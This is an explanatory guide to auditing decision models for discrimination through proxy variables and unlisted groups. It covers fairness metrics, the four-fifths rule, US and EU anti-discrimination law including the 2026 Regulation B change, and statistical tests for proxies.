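# How to detect AI discrimination through proxies and groups nobody thought to protect

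## How a model can disadvantage a group it was never told about

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when decisions based on a computer model put a group of people at an unfair or unlawful disadvantage. Employers use such models to sort job applications, banks to grant credit and set interest rates, and public bodies to decide who gets housing assistance or unemployment benefit. In many of these fields the law forbids basing decisions on certain characteristics, called protected attributes, such as race, sex, age or disability.

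A model can turn down people of one race or sex far more often than another even when its developer has left these protected attributes out of the data to comply with the law. This happens because other columns carry the same information. The model can also disadvantage groups that no legislator thought to name. To detect either kind of harm, an auditor needs to know how the pattern gets into the model.

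### What a model learns from past records

Most of these models use machine learning, in which a program finds correlations in past cases and applies them to new ones. To build a spam filter, a company collects messages that people have labelled "spam" or "not spam", and the program finds which phrases and senders go with each label. A lender can do the same with old loans, labelled by whether they were repaid. The developer has to choose which outcome to predict and which records to learn from. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a report for the Council of Europe, describes how either choice can introduce discrimination.

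The disadvantage can begin with the outcome a model is built to predict. An employer who wants a model to find "good" employees must define "good", and might choose "rarely late". If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, they will be late more often. The model will then score them lower, even if they do every other part of the job better than their colleagues.

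The records can also be flawed. In the 1980s a British medical school built a program to sort its applications, using admission files from earlier years as examples. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the people who selected students in those years had done the same. The *British Medical Journal* concluded that the program was "merely reflecting that already in the system". Similarly, if police officers stop more people in one neighbourhood, their files will overstate that neighbourhood's share of crime.

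*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compares the effect of bad labels with that of having too few examples of a group. The researchers deliberately damaged the training data of seven public datasets and tested the resulting models on untouched data. None of the models had the protected attribute as an input. One dataset, Adult, is used to predict who earns more than $50,000. The model trained on the original data correctly identified a larger share of high-earning men than of high-earning women, with a gap of 8 percentage points. The gap rose to 21 points when the researchers relabelled one in five of the high-earning women as low earners, and to 55 points when they relabelled all of them.

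Removing the disadvantaged group from the training data altogether had a much smaller effect, increasing the difference by a statistically significant amount in only two of eight comparisons. This is evidence against the common view that discrimination comes mainly from having too little data. An auditor who finds a balanced number of rows for each group has therefore learned little about whether the labels are sound.

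### Why deleting the attribute leaves the information in place

A model with no column for sex could still learn to mark women down, because other inputs also carry information about sex. This is called redundant encoding. A proxy for a group the model is not shown is an input, or a combination of inputs, that carries information about who belongs to that group. A first name on a CV is a proxy for sex on its own. Browsing history can be one too, because many visits that each reveal little about a person's sex can reveal more in combination.

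Proxies are harder to detect when they combine several inputs. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives the example of the language a person speaks at home, which is a much better guide to whether that person is an immigrant when the country is also known. Speaking Portuguese at home suggests that someone is an immigrant in Luxembourg, but not in Lisbon. The paper also gives an abstract version, which is most extreme when one input is a fair coin toss. Suppose group membership and the toss are each coded as 0 or 1, and a second input records whether they differ. Neither input alone helps to predict membership, but together they determine it exactly, so an auditor who checked the inputs one at a time would clear both.

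Ceccon and colleagues therefore measure all the inputs at once. They train a second model to predict the protected attribute from everything the first model receives, and score it by the probability that it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The score for sex was 0.93 in the Adult data and 0.998 in a set of chest X-rays, which have no columns to delete. For ethnicity, it was only 0.69 in Compas, a dataset for predicting reoffending, and 0.68 in a dataset on employment.

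Higher scores mostly went with greater damage from bad labels. In the four comparisons with scores above 0.9, relabelling every positive case in the disadvantaged group produced the largest differences between groups. In Compas and the employment data, the same relabelling produced no significant change. A plausible explanation is that a model which can separate the groups learns the bad labels as a pattern about one of them, while a model which cannot separate them spreads the harm over everybody. The advantaged group's results also got worse in the datasets with weak proxies. Comparing datasets would be weak evidence on its own, because they differ in many ways, but the researchers also removed the strongest proxies one by one from a single dataset, and the effect of the bad labels shrank as they did so.

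Tschantz argues against removing every proxy because almost any variable correlates at least weakly with something like race, so the list would never end, and some correlated inputs plainly belong in the model. A genetic test for the sickle-cell variant correlates with race, but it would be odd to call it a stand-in for race in a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia. It helps to distinguish an input's proxy capacity, which is how far one can recover group membership from it, from its proxy use, which is how far the model's output depends on it. An input with high proxy capacity does no harm if the model ignores it, and the inputs that most affect the output may have nothing to do with any protected group.

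### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, 500 from each of two groups. In the first group, 80% live in postcode A and the rest in postcode B. In the second, 20% live in A and the rest in B. The model has no data on group membership. It approves 60% of applicants from A and 30% from B, regardless of group.

| | Approved in postcode A | Approved in postcode B | Total approved | Approval rate |
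|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 240 of 400 | 30 of 100 | 270 of 500 | 54% |
| Second group | 60 of 100 | 120 of 400 | 180 of 500 | 36% |

The second group's approval rate is 18 points lower, or 0.67 times the first group's. In a case this simple the gap is a product of two differences:

(0.80 − 0.20) × (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.18

The left-hand bracket is the difference in where the groups live, which lets postcode act as a proxy. The right-hand bracket is the model's use of postcode. If either is zero, the gap disappears. Real models combine many inputs, and the gap seldom splits into two simple factors, but postcode can still produce a gap only if the groups live in different places and the model uses postcode.

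In this example, the model approves 60% of both groups in postcode A and 30% of both in postcode B. An auditor who controls for postcode, by comparing only people who live in the same postcode, will find no difference between the groups and miss the overall disparity.

Lawyers sort such cases into two main categories. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. The employment law firm Littler says both kinds of claim remain available under US federal and state law.

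### Measuring the gap

The 18 points are a selection-rate gap, the difference between two groups in the share who receive a given decision. An auditor can compute it from the decisions and group memberships alone, without knowing who deserved a loan.

US employment regulation has a rule of thumb for ratios like this 0.67. It comes from guidelines issued in 1978 and shared by several agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work. If the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the guidelines generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). A ratio of 0.67 would fall below that 0.8 threshold if the loans were jobs and the groups were races.

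The same paragraph of the guidelines allows for exceptions in both directions, because the ratio of approval rates doesn't account for sample size. With 500 people in each group, the difference between approval rates of 54% and 36% is 5.7 standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance. With 50 in each group, and 27 and 18 approvals, the ratio is still 0.67, but the difference is 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. With 5,000 in each group and approval rates of 50% and 42%, the ratio is 0.84, which passes, although the difference is about eight standard errors.

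*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) traces the rule to California in 1972. One participant recalled that 80% was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%, and that it suited officials who could not be expected to run statistical tests. The federal agencies wrote that the rule "is not intended as a legal definition". Courts give more weight to significance tests, and the US rules on fair lending do not mention four-fifths in this context. Yet fairness software often reports the ratio as "disparate impact", which can lead developers to assume wrongly that a score of 0.81 means their model is legally safe.

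The EEOC may soon drop the rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. The National Law Review gave November 2026 as the projected date for a final rule rescinding them, taking effect in January 2027, and noted that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. In June 2026, the federal contracting rules still contained a copy, eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*. An auditor can still compute the ratio as a quick screen even if the guidelines are rescinded.

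Gaps in error rates take the true outcome into account. The most common measure is the difference between groups in the true positive rate, which is the percentage of people who would have repaid that were given the loan. Ceccon and colleagues also use the difference in balanced accuracy, which averages the true positive rate with the percentage of people who would not have repaid that were refused.

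These measures can disagree about the same set of decisions. In the example, the model approved 270 people in the first group and 180 in the second, so the selection-rate gap is 18 points regardless of who would have repaid. If exactly those 450 people would have repaid, the model made no mistakes and every error-rate gap is zero. If instead 270 people in each group would have repaid, including everyone who got a loan, the true positive rate is 100% in the first group and 67% in the second, a gap of 33 points.

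The lender also can't always close both gaps. In the world without mistakes, suppose the lender evens out the approval rates by approving 225 people from each group. At least 45 people in the first group who would have repaid are now denied loans, and at least 45 in the second get loans they will not repay. Whenever the true repayment rates differ between groups, a model that makes no errors must have a selection-rate gap.

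Error rates take merit into account, but they are only as reliable as the record of true outcomes, which can contain biased labels. In an example from Tschantz, a parole board can record who was convicted again but not who reoffended, because some people who reoffend are never convicted and some convictions are false. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Ceccon and colleagues therefore favour the selection-rate gap where reliable outcomes are hard to get, as in hiring, credit and criminal justice. They favour the true positive rate where the record is reasonably accurate and missing a case does harm, as in medical diagnosis.

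The choice of population can affect a finding of discrimination as much as the choice of measure can. Watkins and Chen ask whether to compare the women among Brooklyn's firefighters with the women of Brooklyn or of all New York City, and report that some discrimination claims failed because the comparison population was too broad. The strength of a proxy can also depend on the population. Tschantz imagines an input whose correlation with a protected attribute is strong across the United States, absent in Georgia and strong again in Atlanta, so an employer in Georgia would learn very little from a vendor's test on national data.

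### Three situations that need different methods

Sometimes the auditor knows both the group and the input that may act as a proxy for it. The standard example is postcode as a proxy for race in a segregated city. The auditor can change the postcode, keep the rest of the application fixed, and see whether the output changes. Census figures on who lives where may be enough to estimate how well postcode predicts race, even if no applicant's race is on file.

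In other cases the auditor has a protected group in mind, but nobody has suspected the input that reveals membership, perhaps because it is a combination like language and country. A list of suspected proxies would miss it, so the auditor has to start from the group, by measuring the gap in outcomes or by training a model to predict membership from all the inputs, and then work back to the inputs responsible. Both approaches require knowing, or at least estimating, who belongs to the group.

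The last situation involves an unlisted group, a set of people whom the model treats alike but whom neither the law nor the auditor named in advance. Applicants who fill in the form on an old phone after midnight might be one. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that most discrimination statutes do not cover such a group if it does not correlate with a protected characteristic, though the treatment may still be unfair, for instance because it reinforces social inequality. No record of membership exists, so the auditor must search the decisions for sets of people who fare unusually badly. A search through thousands of possible sets will turn up some by chance, so the auditor must confirm any finding on fresh data and also check who is in the group. If the midnight applicants turn out to be mostly shift workers from one ethnic minority, the auditor has found an unsuspected proxy for a protected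 group, and ordinary discrimination law applies.

### The order of an audit

It makes sense to begin with the work that needs the least access. An auditor can check inputs for proxies before having access to the model, and there is little point in judging a gap before establishing that it is real. Records of people's group membership are usually the hardest data to get. The EEOC guidelines tell employers to keep these records by sex, race and ethnic group. If an employer has not kept them and also has too few people from a group in the job, the guidelines allow agencies to infer adverse impact. Many other organisations hold no such records, so their auditors have to use imputed membership, which is the probability that a person belongs to a group, estimated from other data such as surname and address.

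| Step | Data the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Choose the groups, the decision and the comparison population | A description of the system's purpose, its inputs and the outcome it predicts |
| Test the inputs for proxy capacity | The inputs, with group membership for at least a sample of people |
| Test the model for proxy use | The means to run the model on altered inputs, or its internal workings |
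| Estimate the gaps between groups | Decisions with recorded or imputed membership, plus true outcomes for error rates |
| Search for unlisted groups | Inputs and decisions for many people, with true outcomes if the search is for errors, and a fresh set for confirmation |
| Probe a language model, if the system contains one | Paired tests: two versions of the same case that differ in one feature |
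| Judge the findings | The reasons for using each input, and the results of alternative models with smaller gaps |
| Monitor after deployment | Dated decisions and outcomes, and a log of changes to the model and to the people it serves |

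## What anti-discrimination law counts as discrimination by proxy

The loan model in the worked example approved 54% of one group and 36% of the other because it used postcode. Suppose the groups are races. In the United States, that gap can support a lawsuit if the loans are mortgages. If they are personal loans, the federal regulator has held since July 2026 that the gap breaks no federal credit rule unless the lender used postcode in order to favour or disadvantage a race. In the European Union, the lender would have to justify using postcode, and if it had used an input tied closely enough to race, it would generally not be allowed to offer a justification. Measuring only the gap gives an auditor evidence on just some of these questions, so it helps to establish which legal question applies before choosing a test.

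### Intent and effect in US law

A US claim of disparate treatment requires either explicit use of the protected attribute or proof of a discriminatory purpose. The Supreme Court explained what counts as purpose in two constitutional cases about government jobs. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the Washington police had failed a written test far more often than white applicants, and the Court held that the difference alone did not prove discrimination. *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) concerned a state law that put veterans, nearly all of them men, ahead of other candidates. Legislators could foresee the harm to women, but the Court required proof that they had acted at least partly "because of" that harm, not merely "in spite of" it.

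A developer who keeps postcode in a loan model because it predicts repayment, knowing that it will disadvantage one race, is acting in spite of the harm rather than because of it. An audit that reveals the gap therefore does not prove disparate treatment. Any proof will be in the records of why the developer chose the input. In his 2026 essay *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, the law professor Keith Swisher calls the intent cases "essentially useless" against algorithms, because a statistical optimisation process has no intent, though the people who build or deploy it may.

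In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed discrimination claims without proof of intent. The company required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers at a higher rate than white workers, and the company could not show that they were related to the work. In a disparate-impact claim, the claimant first shows that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice as a business necessity, but the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that serves the same purpose.

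Swisher argues that claimants get stuck at the first step because they have to name the practice that causes the disparity. If a model combines a hundred inputs, there may be no single input that causes it. The difficulty is real, but Swisher overstates it for employment. Since 1991, the federal statute has let a claimant treat a whole decision process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis.

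The two kinds of claim fared differently in *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over forty and disabled, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and was rejected every time. In 2024 a federal court in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims continue. In May 2025 it certified a collective action, which allows other applicants to join. The disparate-impact claims were still pending when Swisher's essay appeared.

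In the most recent ruling he reports, from 29 May 2026, the court refused Mobley's request for Workday's own bias-testing data. It accepted Workday's argument that its lawyers had selected the data, that the testing was for legal advice, and that no regulator or other outsider had seen the data. The court noted, however, that Mobley might still be able to get the underlying data. Law firms have since advised employers to run bias tests under the direction of counsel. As a result, people suing a company may have to estimate the size of a gap that the company has already measured.

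### Inextricable links in EU law

EU law has a similar pair of categories but divides them differently. Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment on grounds of a protected attribute. The claimant does not have to prove intent to discriminate, and the defendant can almost never justify the treatment. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the defendant shows that the rule is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a ride-hailing company whose facial recognition makes more errors for some groups. The company might argue that it has no other feasible way to keep passengers safe.

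A proxy usually leads to a claim of indirect discrimination, but courts treat a criterion as the protected attribute itself if they regard the two as inextricably linked. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer had directly discriminated on grounds of sex by turning down a woman because she was pregnant. Most women are not pregnant at any given time, but only women can be refused a job for being pregnant. If the Court had called pregnancy a neutral criterion, employers could have defended such refusals by pointing to the cost of maternity leave.

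It is less clear how closely a criterion must be linked to a protected attribute. The UK courts, whose case law developed alongside the EU's, require everyone the criterion disadvantages to have the attribute, but it need not disadvantage everyone who has it. Their standard case is *James v Eastleigh* (1990), about a swimming pool that was free for people who had reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Between those ages, men had to pay and women did not, so the policy discriminated directly against men, even though it did not disadvantage younger men.

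The Court of Justice has gone a little further. In *WABE* (2021), it held that an employer's ban on all visible political, philosophical and religious signs was not direct discrimination, but that a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be, because some religions require a head covering. The second ban might also affect people who wear large signs for political reasons, so those affected need not all be religious. The Court had already set a limit in *Jyske Finans* (2017), where it refused to presume that people born in one country share an ethnic origin.

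Weerts and colleagues think that most of these results can be explained by asking whether the criterion would have applied to the person but for the protected attribute. A man of 62, for example, would have reached retirement age if he were a woman. They conclude that direct discrimination needs a deterministic link between criterion and attribute, while a statistical link is enough for indirect discrimination. They acknowledge that the case law is sometimes inconsistent, and no court has put the distinction in those terms. On their reading, postcode in the loan example clearly falls under indirect discrimination, because a fifth of the first group live in postcode B and face the lower approval rate too.

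A combination of inputs can also have a deterministic link to a protected characteristic. Suppose a school admitted only boys until a certain year. Attendance alone is now weak evidence of a person's sex, but every former pupil above a certain age is a man. It is unclear how elaborate a combination the courts will accept as a proxy, and a machine-learning model could rely on one that nobody has noticed.

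The criterion must also have had a significant influence on the outcome, though it need not be the main cause. In the UK case *B v A*, a manager dismissed an employee after their romantic relationship ended, and she argued that this would not have happened to a man. The tribunal rejected her claim because the manager had dismissed her over the breakdown of the relationship, and her sex was only part of the background.

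Once a claimant has proved both the link and the influence, showing that the criterion makes predictions more accurate generally does not help the defendant. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice ruled that insurers could not use sex to set premiums, even though sex helps predict claims.

### Competing definitions of proxy discrimination

Lawyers and computer scientists use "proxy discrimination" in at least three ways. In the older American usage, it meant deliberately using a neutral criterion to exclude a group. The best-known example is redlining, or denying services to neighbourhoods because of who lives there.

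Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, two American law professors, dropped the requirement of intent. As Weerts and colleagues summarise their definition, an input is an objectionable proxy if it predicts the outcome because of its link to the protected attribute. For example, a health insurer's model might use membership of a support group for Huntington's disease, which predicts medical costs only because members tend to carry the gene that causes the disease. Suppose instead that education changes the vocabulary people use in job applications and makes them less likely to be religious. A hiring model that favours educated vocabulary will then disadvantage religious applicants, but the vocabulary predicts performance because of its link to education, not religion. Prince and Schwarcz would call this ordinary indirect discrimination.

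Weerts and colleagues adapt Tschantz's distinction between proxy capacity and proxy use to EU direct discrimination. For proxy capacity, they require the proxy to be inextricably linked to a protected characteristic. For proxy use, they require it to influence the output in a way that leaves the person worse off. They offer these tests as a way to find warning signs, and caution that a model that passes may still directly discriminate on other grounds.

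A hypothetical car insurer shows how much the definitions differ. Its model uses whether drivers work part-time or full-time, but not their sex. Each year, 10% of men and 6% of women make a claim, regardless of their working hours. Women make up 80% of drivers who work part-time and 40% of those who work full-time, so 6.8% of part-timers and 8.4% of full-timers make a claim. The model therefore charges full-timers more, and men pay more on average.

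Under the deliberate-substitution definition, using working hours is proxy discrimination if the insurer added them to the model to get around the ban on using sex, but not if they were simply one of two hundred columns in its customer database. The claims data are the same in both cases, so only the insurer's internal records can show its motive.

The model meets Prince and Schwarcz's definition regardless of motive. Among men, part-timers and full-timers claim equally often, and the same is true among women, so working hours predict claims only because they indicate sex. The definition would not cover the model if part-timers of both sexes claimed less because they drove fewer miles. To tell these situations apart, an auditor needs claims records broken down by both sex and hours. In real data, the difference between part-timers and full-timers will often be smaller within each sex than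 overall, but not zero. Somebody will then have to decide how much of the predictive power of working hours can come from sex before the model counts as discriminating by proxy.

The model does not meet the conditions Weerts and colleagues set. Forty per cent of the full-timers who pay more are women, and a man cannot say he would have worked part-time but for his sex. In the EU, this would therefore be indirect discrimination, which the insurer could try to justify. A court might not be persuaded, since working hours improve the prediction only by providing information about sex, which the insurer may not use. If the model instead charged more to people who had taken maternity leave, everyone paying extra would be a woman. That would very probably be direct discrimination, and the insurer could not defend it by showing that these drivers make more claims.

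### The 2026 change to US credit rules

The deliberate-substitution definition has recently become more important in the United States. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of race, sex, age and several other attributes. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Act, recognised an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency now responsible for the regulation, removed that test in April 2026. The final rule, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July. A neutral criterion now violates the regulation only if it functions as a proxy for a protected attribute and somebody designed or applied it intending to help or harm people because of that attribute.

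The CFPB's main argument is about the wording of the credit act. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, largely because that act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling on grounds such as race, which the Court read as referring to consequences. The credit act has no comparable phrase, and the CFPB reads "on the basis of" as referring to the lender's reasons. The regulators who wrote the effects test had relied on congressional committee reports, including one from 1976 in which a Senate committee told courts they could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB considers such reports too weak to outweigh the text.

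The agency also argued on policy grounds that lenders who fear liability might adjust their policies with race in mind, which it thinks could conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It added that disparate-impact liability burdens AI developers and could hold back models that would extend credit to more people.

The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that now represents plaintiffs challenging the rule, argues against it from the act's wording in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. NCLC points out that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, and that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it wrote the credit act. Regulators of both parties then read the act the same way for fifty years.

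Some commenters made an argument that looks stronger. The part of the Fair Housing Act that covers mortgage lending does not mention effects either, yet the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under it. The CFPB replies that the same part contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if such claims did not exist, and that the credit act has no such exemption. That distinction is reasonable, but the Court explained so little of this part of its decision that it is hard to say how much the decision relied on the exemption.

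Commenters also warned that intent is especially hard to prove when a model makes the decision. The agency answered that this difficulty follows from what Congress enacted, and that lenders remain liable for deliberate proxies. If a model learns a proxy in training that nobody intended, the lender has not violated Regulation B as the CFPB now reads the law, however large a gap between groups an auditor finds.

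A good deal of liability survives elsewhere:

- **Housing:** The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages, home-equity loans and loans for home improvement. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, but NCLC notes that claims under the act remain available regardless.
- **State law:** According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a law firm's guide for lenders, the laws of California, New York, Massachusetts and other states still authorise claims based on effects. These can reach car loans, credit cards and personal loans, which the Fair Housing Act mostly does not.
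- **Private lawsuits under the credit act:** Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted disparate-impact claims under the credit act in 1982, two others have assumed without deciding that they exist, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

The law firm Husch Blackwell therefore advises lenders to keep testing their models. Some lenders had asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race or sex for these tests. The agency declined to add anything to the regulation, but the firm takes the agency's response as a signal that the practice is still allowed.

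Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. Two fair-lending nonprofits and two consultancies filed the first in Washington on 27 May 2026. They claim that the rule is arbitrary, contrary to law and beyond the CFPB's authority, and that the agency did not follow the required procedures (Orrick, *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule eliminating disparate-impact*, 2026). They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments are scheduled to run until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Consumer Finance Monitor expects the losing side to appeal and thinks the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). Lenders are subject to the new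 rule unless a court sets it aside.

### A legal threshold on mutual information

Swisher wants legislators to go the other way and make liability depend on statistics alone. His proposal uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If X is race and Y is the model's decision, then

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where the sum runs over every combination of race and decision. With two groups of equal size and a yes-or-no decision, the result is between 0 bits, when the decision reveals nothing about race, and 1 bit, when it reveals race completely.

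In his example, a hiring model recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. The four combinations of race and decision have probabilities of 0.40, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.40, and each would be 0.25 if race and decision were unrelated. The first and last are therefore 1.6 times as common as they would be by chance, and the other two 0.4 times as common, so the formula gives

0.8 × log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.278 bits

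Swisher suggests a ceiling of, for example, 0.1 bits. A model above it would be presumed discriminatory, and its user would have to show that exceeding the ceiling serves a compelling interest and that no less discriminatory design exists. The claimant would not need to prove intent or identify the input responsible.

One objection to Swisher's proposal is that the number may be high for a good reason. Suppose the hiring tool only checked whether applicants held a licence that the law requires for the job, and 400 of the white applicants and 100 of the Black applicants held one. The tool would make no mistakes and would still score 0.278 bits. Swisher can answer that he proposes only a presumption, which an employer could rebut by pointing to the licence. But that only moves the hard question of what counts as a legitimate predictor to the rebuttal, where the employer faces a stricter standard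 than business necessity.

The test also probably does not detect proxies specifically. For a yes-or-no decision, mutual information is zero exactly when every group has the same selection rate. The test therefore measures the gap in selection rates on another scale, and cannot show whether a proxy caused the gap or which group was selected less often.

On that scale, a ceiling of 0.1 bits would be lenient. The loan model from the worked example fails the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.67 but scores only 0.024 bits. A model that approved two-thirds of one group and one-third of another of the same size would score 0.08 bits and pass. The ceiling is most lenient when few people are selected. An employer that hired 5% of one group and nobody from another of equal size would score about 0.025 bits, a quarter of the ceiling. Swisher accepts that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary and expects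 agencies to adjust it with experience, but no single number will work for both hiring and lending if their selection rates are very different.

The proposal would also face the constitutional argument that the CFPB used against the effects test. Swisher replies that a ceiling constrains a system's design and does not treat any individual differently because of race, though he concedes that a hostile court might disagree.

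The table matches each legal question to the evidence an auditor would need to answer it.

| Legal question | Where it arises | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did somebody choose an input in order to favour or harm a group? | US disparate treatment, including what remains under Regulation B | Design records and correspondence showing why the developer kept the input; a gap alone is not enough |
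| Does a neutral practice burden a protected group more? | US disparate impact in employment, housing and some state credit law; EU indirect discrimination | Selection rates by recorded or imputed group, with a significance test and a defensible comparison population |
| Is the practice justified? | The defence to either of those claims | Proof that the model predicts something the organisation legitimately needs to know, and the results of less discriminatory alternatives |
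| Is a criterion inextricably linked to a protected attribute, and did it influence the outcome? | EU direct discrimination | A count of who falls under the criterion, a reason why the link is more than statistical, and the model's output when the criterion changes |
| Does an input predict only because it reveals the attribute? | Prince and Schwarcz's definition | True outcomes for people with and without the input, compared within each protected group |
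| Does the decision reveal too much about group membership? | Swisher's proposal, not yet law | Decisions and group membership for a sample, and a threshold suited to the selection rate |

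## Testing whether an input reveals a protected group and whether the model uses it

US lenders have checked their models for proxies for decades. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) describes their routine, based on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors. Most lenders start by going through the list of inputs, removing protected attributes and asking whether each remaining input has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. Analysts then look for inputs that are "highly correlated with a prohibited basis". Many lenders sort the inputs into red, yellow and green lists. Red inputs may not go into a model, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible relationship to credit. Models used to approve or price loans get the closest review.

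The term "highly correlated" doesn't specify a measure or a threshold. Correlation also measures only proxy capacity, so an auditor needs separate tests for proxy use. The tests below all use a table with one row per person, and most need each person's group membership, either recorded or imputed.

### Average measures of proxy capacity

The simplest measure is the correlation between the input and group membership, which works well when the relationship is roughly linear. Mutual information also detects curved relationships. Swisher wants to apply it to a model's decisions, but it can be applied to inputs too. Another option is to train a classifier to predict membership, as Ceccon and colleagues did. A classifier given every input at once can also detect combinations of inputs that reveal membership. However, a high score doesn't show which inputs are responsible, and with a few hundred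 inputs the score will often be high.

The auditor should choose the measure of association and the population before looking at the results. Tschantz warns of "proxy fishing," because there are so many possible measures and populations that an auditor who tries enough of them can accuse almost any input of being a proxy.

All three measures are averages over everybody, so they can miss an input that completely reveals which group a few people belong to. Suppose an application form asks whether people belong to a certain club, and 2% of one group do but nobody in another group of the same size does. The table compares this input with postcode from the loan example, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other live in postcode A.

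| | Postcode | Club membership |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with group | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Mutual information, out of a possible 1 bit | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Classifier score, where 0.5 is guessing | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Highest share of one group at any value | 80% | 100% |

Only 100 of the 10,000 applicants belong to the club. Knowing that the other 9,900 are not members gives almost no information about their group, which lowers the averages. An auditor who ranked inputs by any of the first three measures would put club membership near the bottom of the list. Yet a model built from decision trees can single out one value of one input, so it could reject all 100 club members, who are all from the same group.

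### A local test for revealing values

*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test based on the last row of that table. Nirek Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has patent applications pending on some of the methods, so it has a commercial interest in their adoption.

The test takes one input and one group at a time:

1. Work out the group's share of all the people in the data, called π.
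2. Divide the input's values into regions. For a category such as occupation, each value is a region. For a number such as income, sort people by it and cut the list into bins of equal size.
3. Calculate the group's share of the people in each region, and take the highest.
4. Flag the input if that share is at least T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

B is the strength of evidence the auditor requires, expressed as a Bayes factor. It is how many times more common a region must be among members of the group than among everyone else. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person in the region belongs to the group are B times the odds for the whole population. T is those odds written as a share.

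With B set to 19, a group that makes up half the population has a threshold of 0.95. For a group that makes up 3%, the overall odds are 0.03 to 0.97, or about 0.031. Multiplying by 19 gives odds of 0.59, so the threshold is a share of about 0.37. If the auditor instead used a cutoff of 0.95 for every group, the test would miss almost every proxy for a small minority, because an input would need a Bayes factor of about 614 to count as a proxy for the 3% group. For a group that makes up 80%, it would need a Bayes factor of only 4.75.

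The club fails Sharma's test at any value of B. Postcode passes at B = 19, because the first group makes up 80% of postcode A and the implied Bayes factor is only 4. This is a serious limitation of the test, because postcode produced an 18-point gap in approvals, while refusing every club member would produce a gap of 2 points. The local test can therefore only supplement the averages.

Sharma uses 19 only as an illustration and leaves the choice of B to each organisation. One suggestion is to calculate the implied Bayes factors of inputs that reviewers have already accepted, such as credit scores, and use them as reference points. That would make a lender consistent with its past decisions, including any bad ones.

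The auditor must also choose the size of the bins. The highest share is π with a single bin and always 100% with one person per bin. Small bins find small pockets but raise more false alarms, because the test uses the highest of many noisy shares. Suppose an auditor divides 10,000 applicants into 1,000 bins of ten and tests for a group that makes up 3% of them. A bin with four members of the group passes the threshold of 0.37. If the input has nothing to do with the group, the chance that at least one bin passes is still about 14%. An audit of 200 such inputs would flag about 27 of them by chance.

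Sharma therefore recommends comparing the threshold with a lower confidence bound on each share instead of the share. In this example, a bin of ten would then need seven members, which would almost never happen by chance. But the bound does not fully correct for testing many regions, because an input with several regions just under the threshold has several chances to pass it by accident. Bin edges can cause the opposite error by splitting a pocket between two bins and lowering the share in each.

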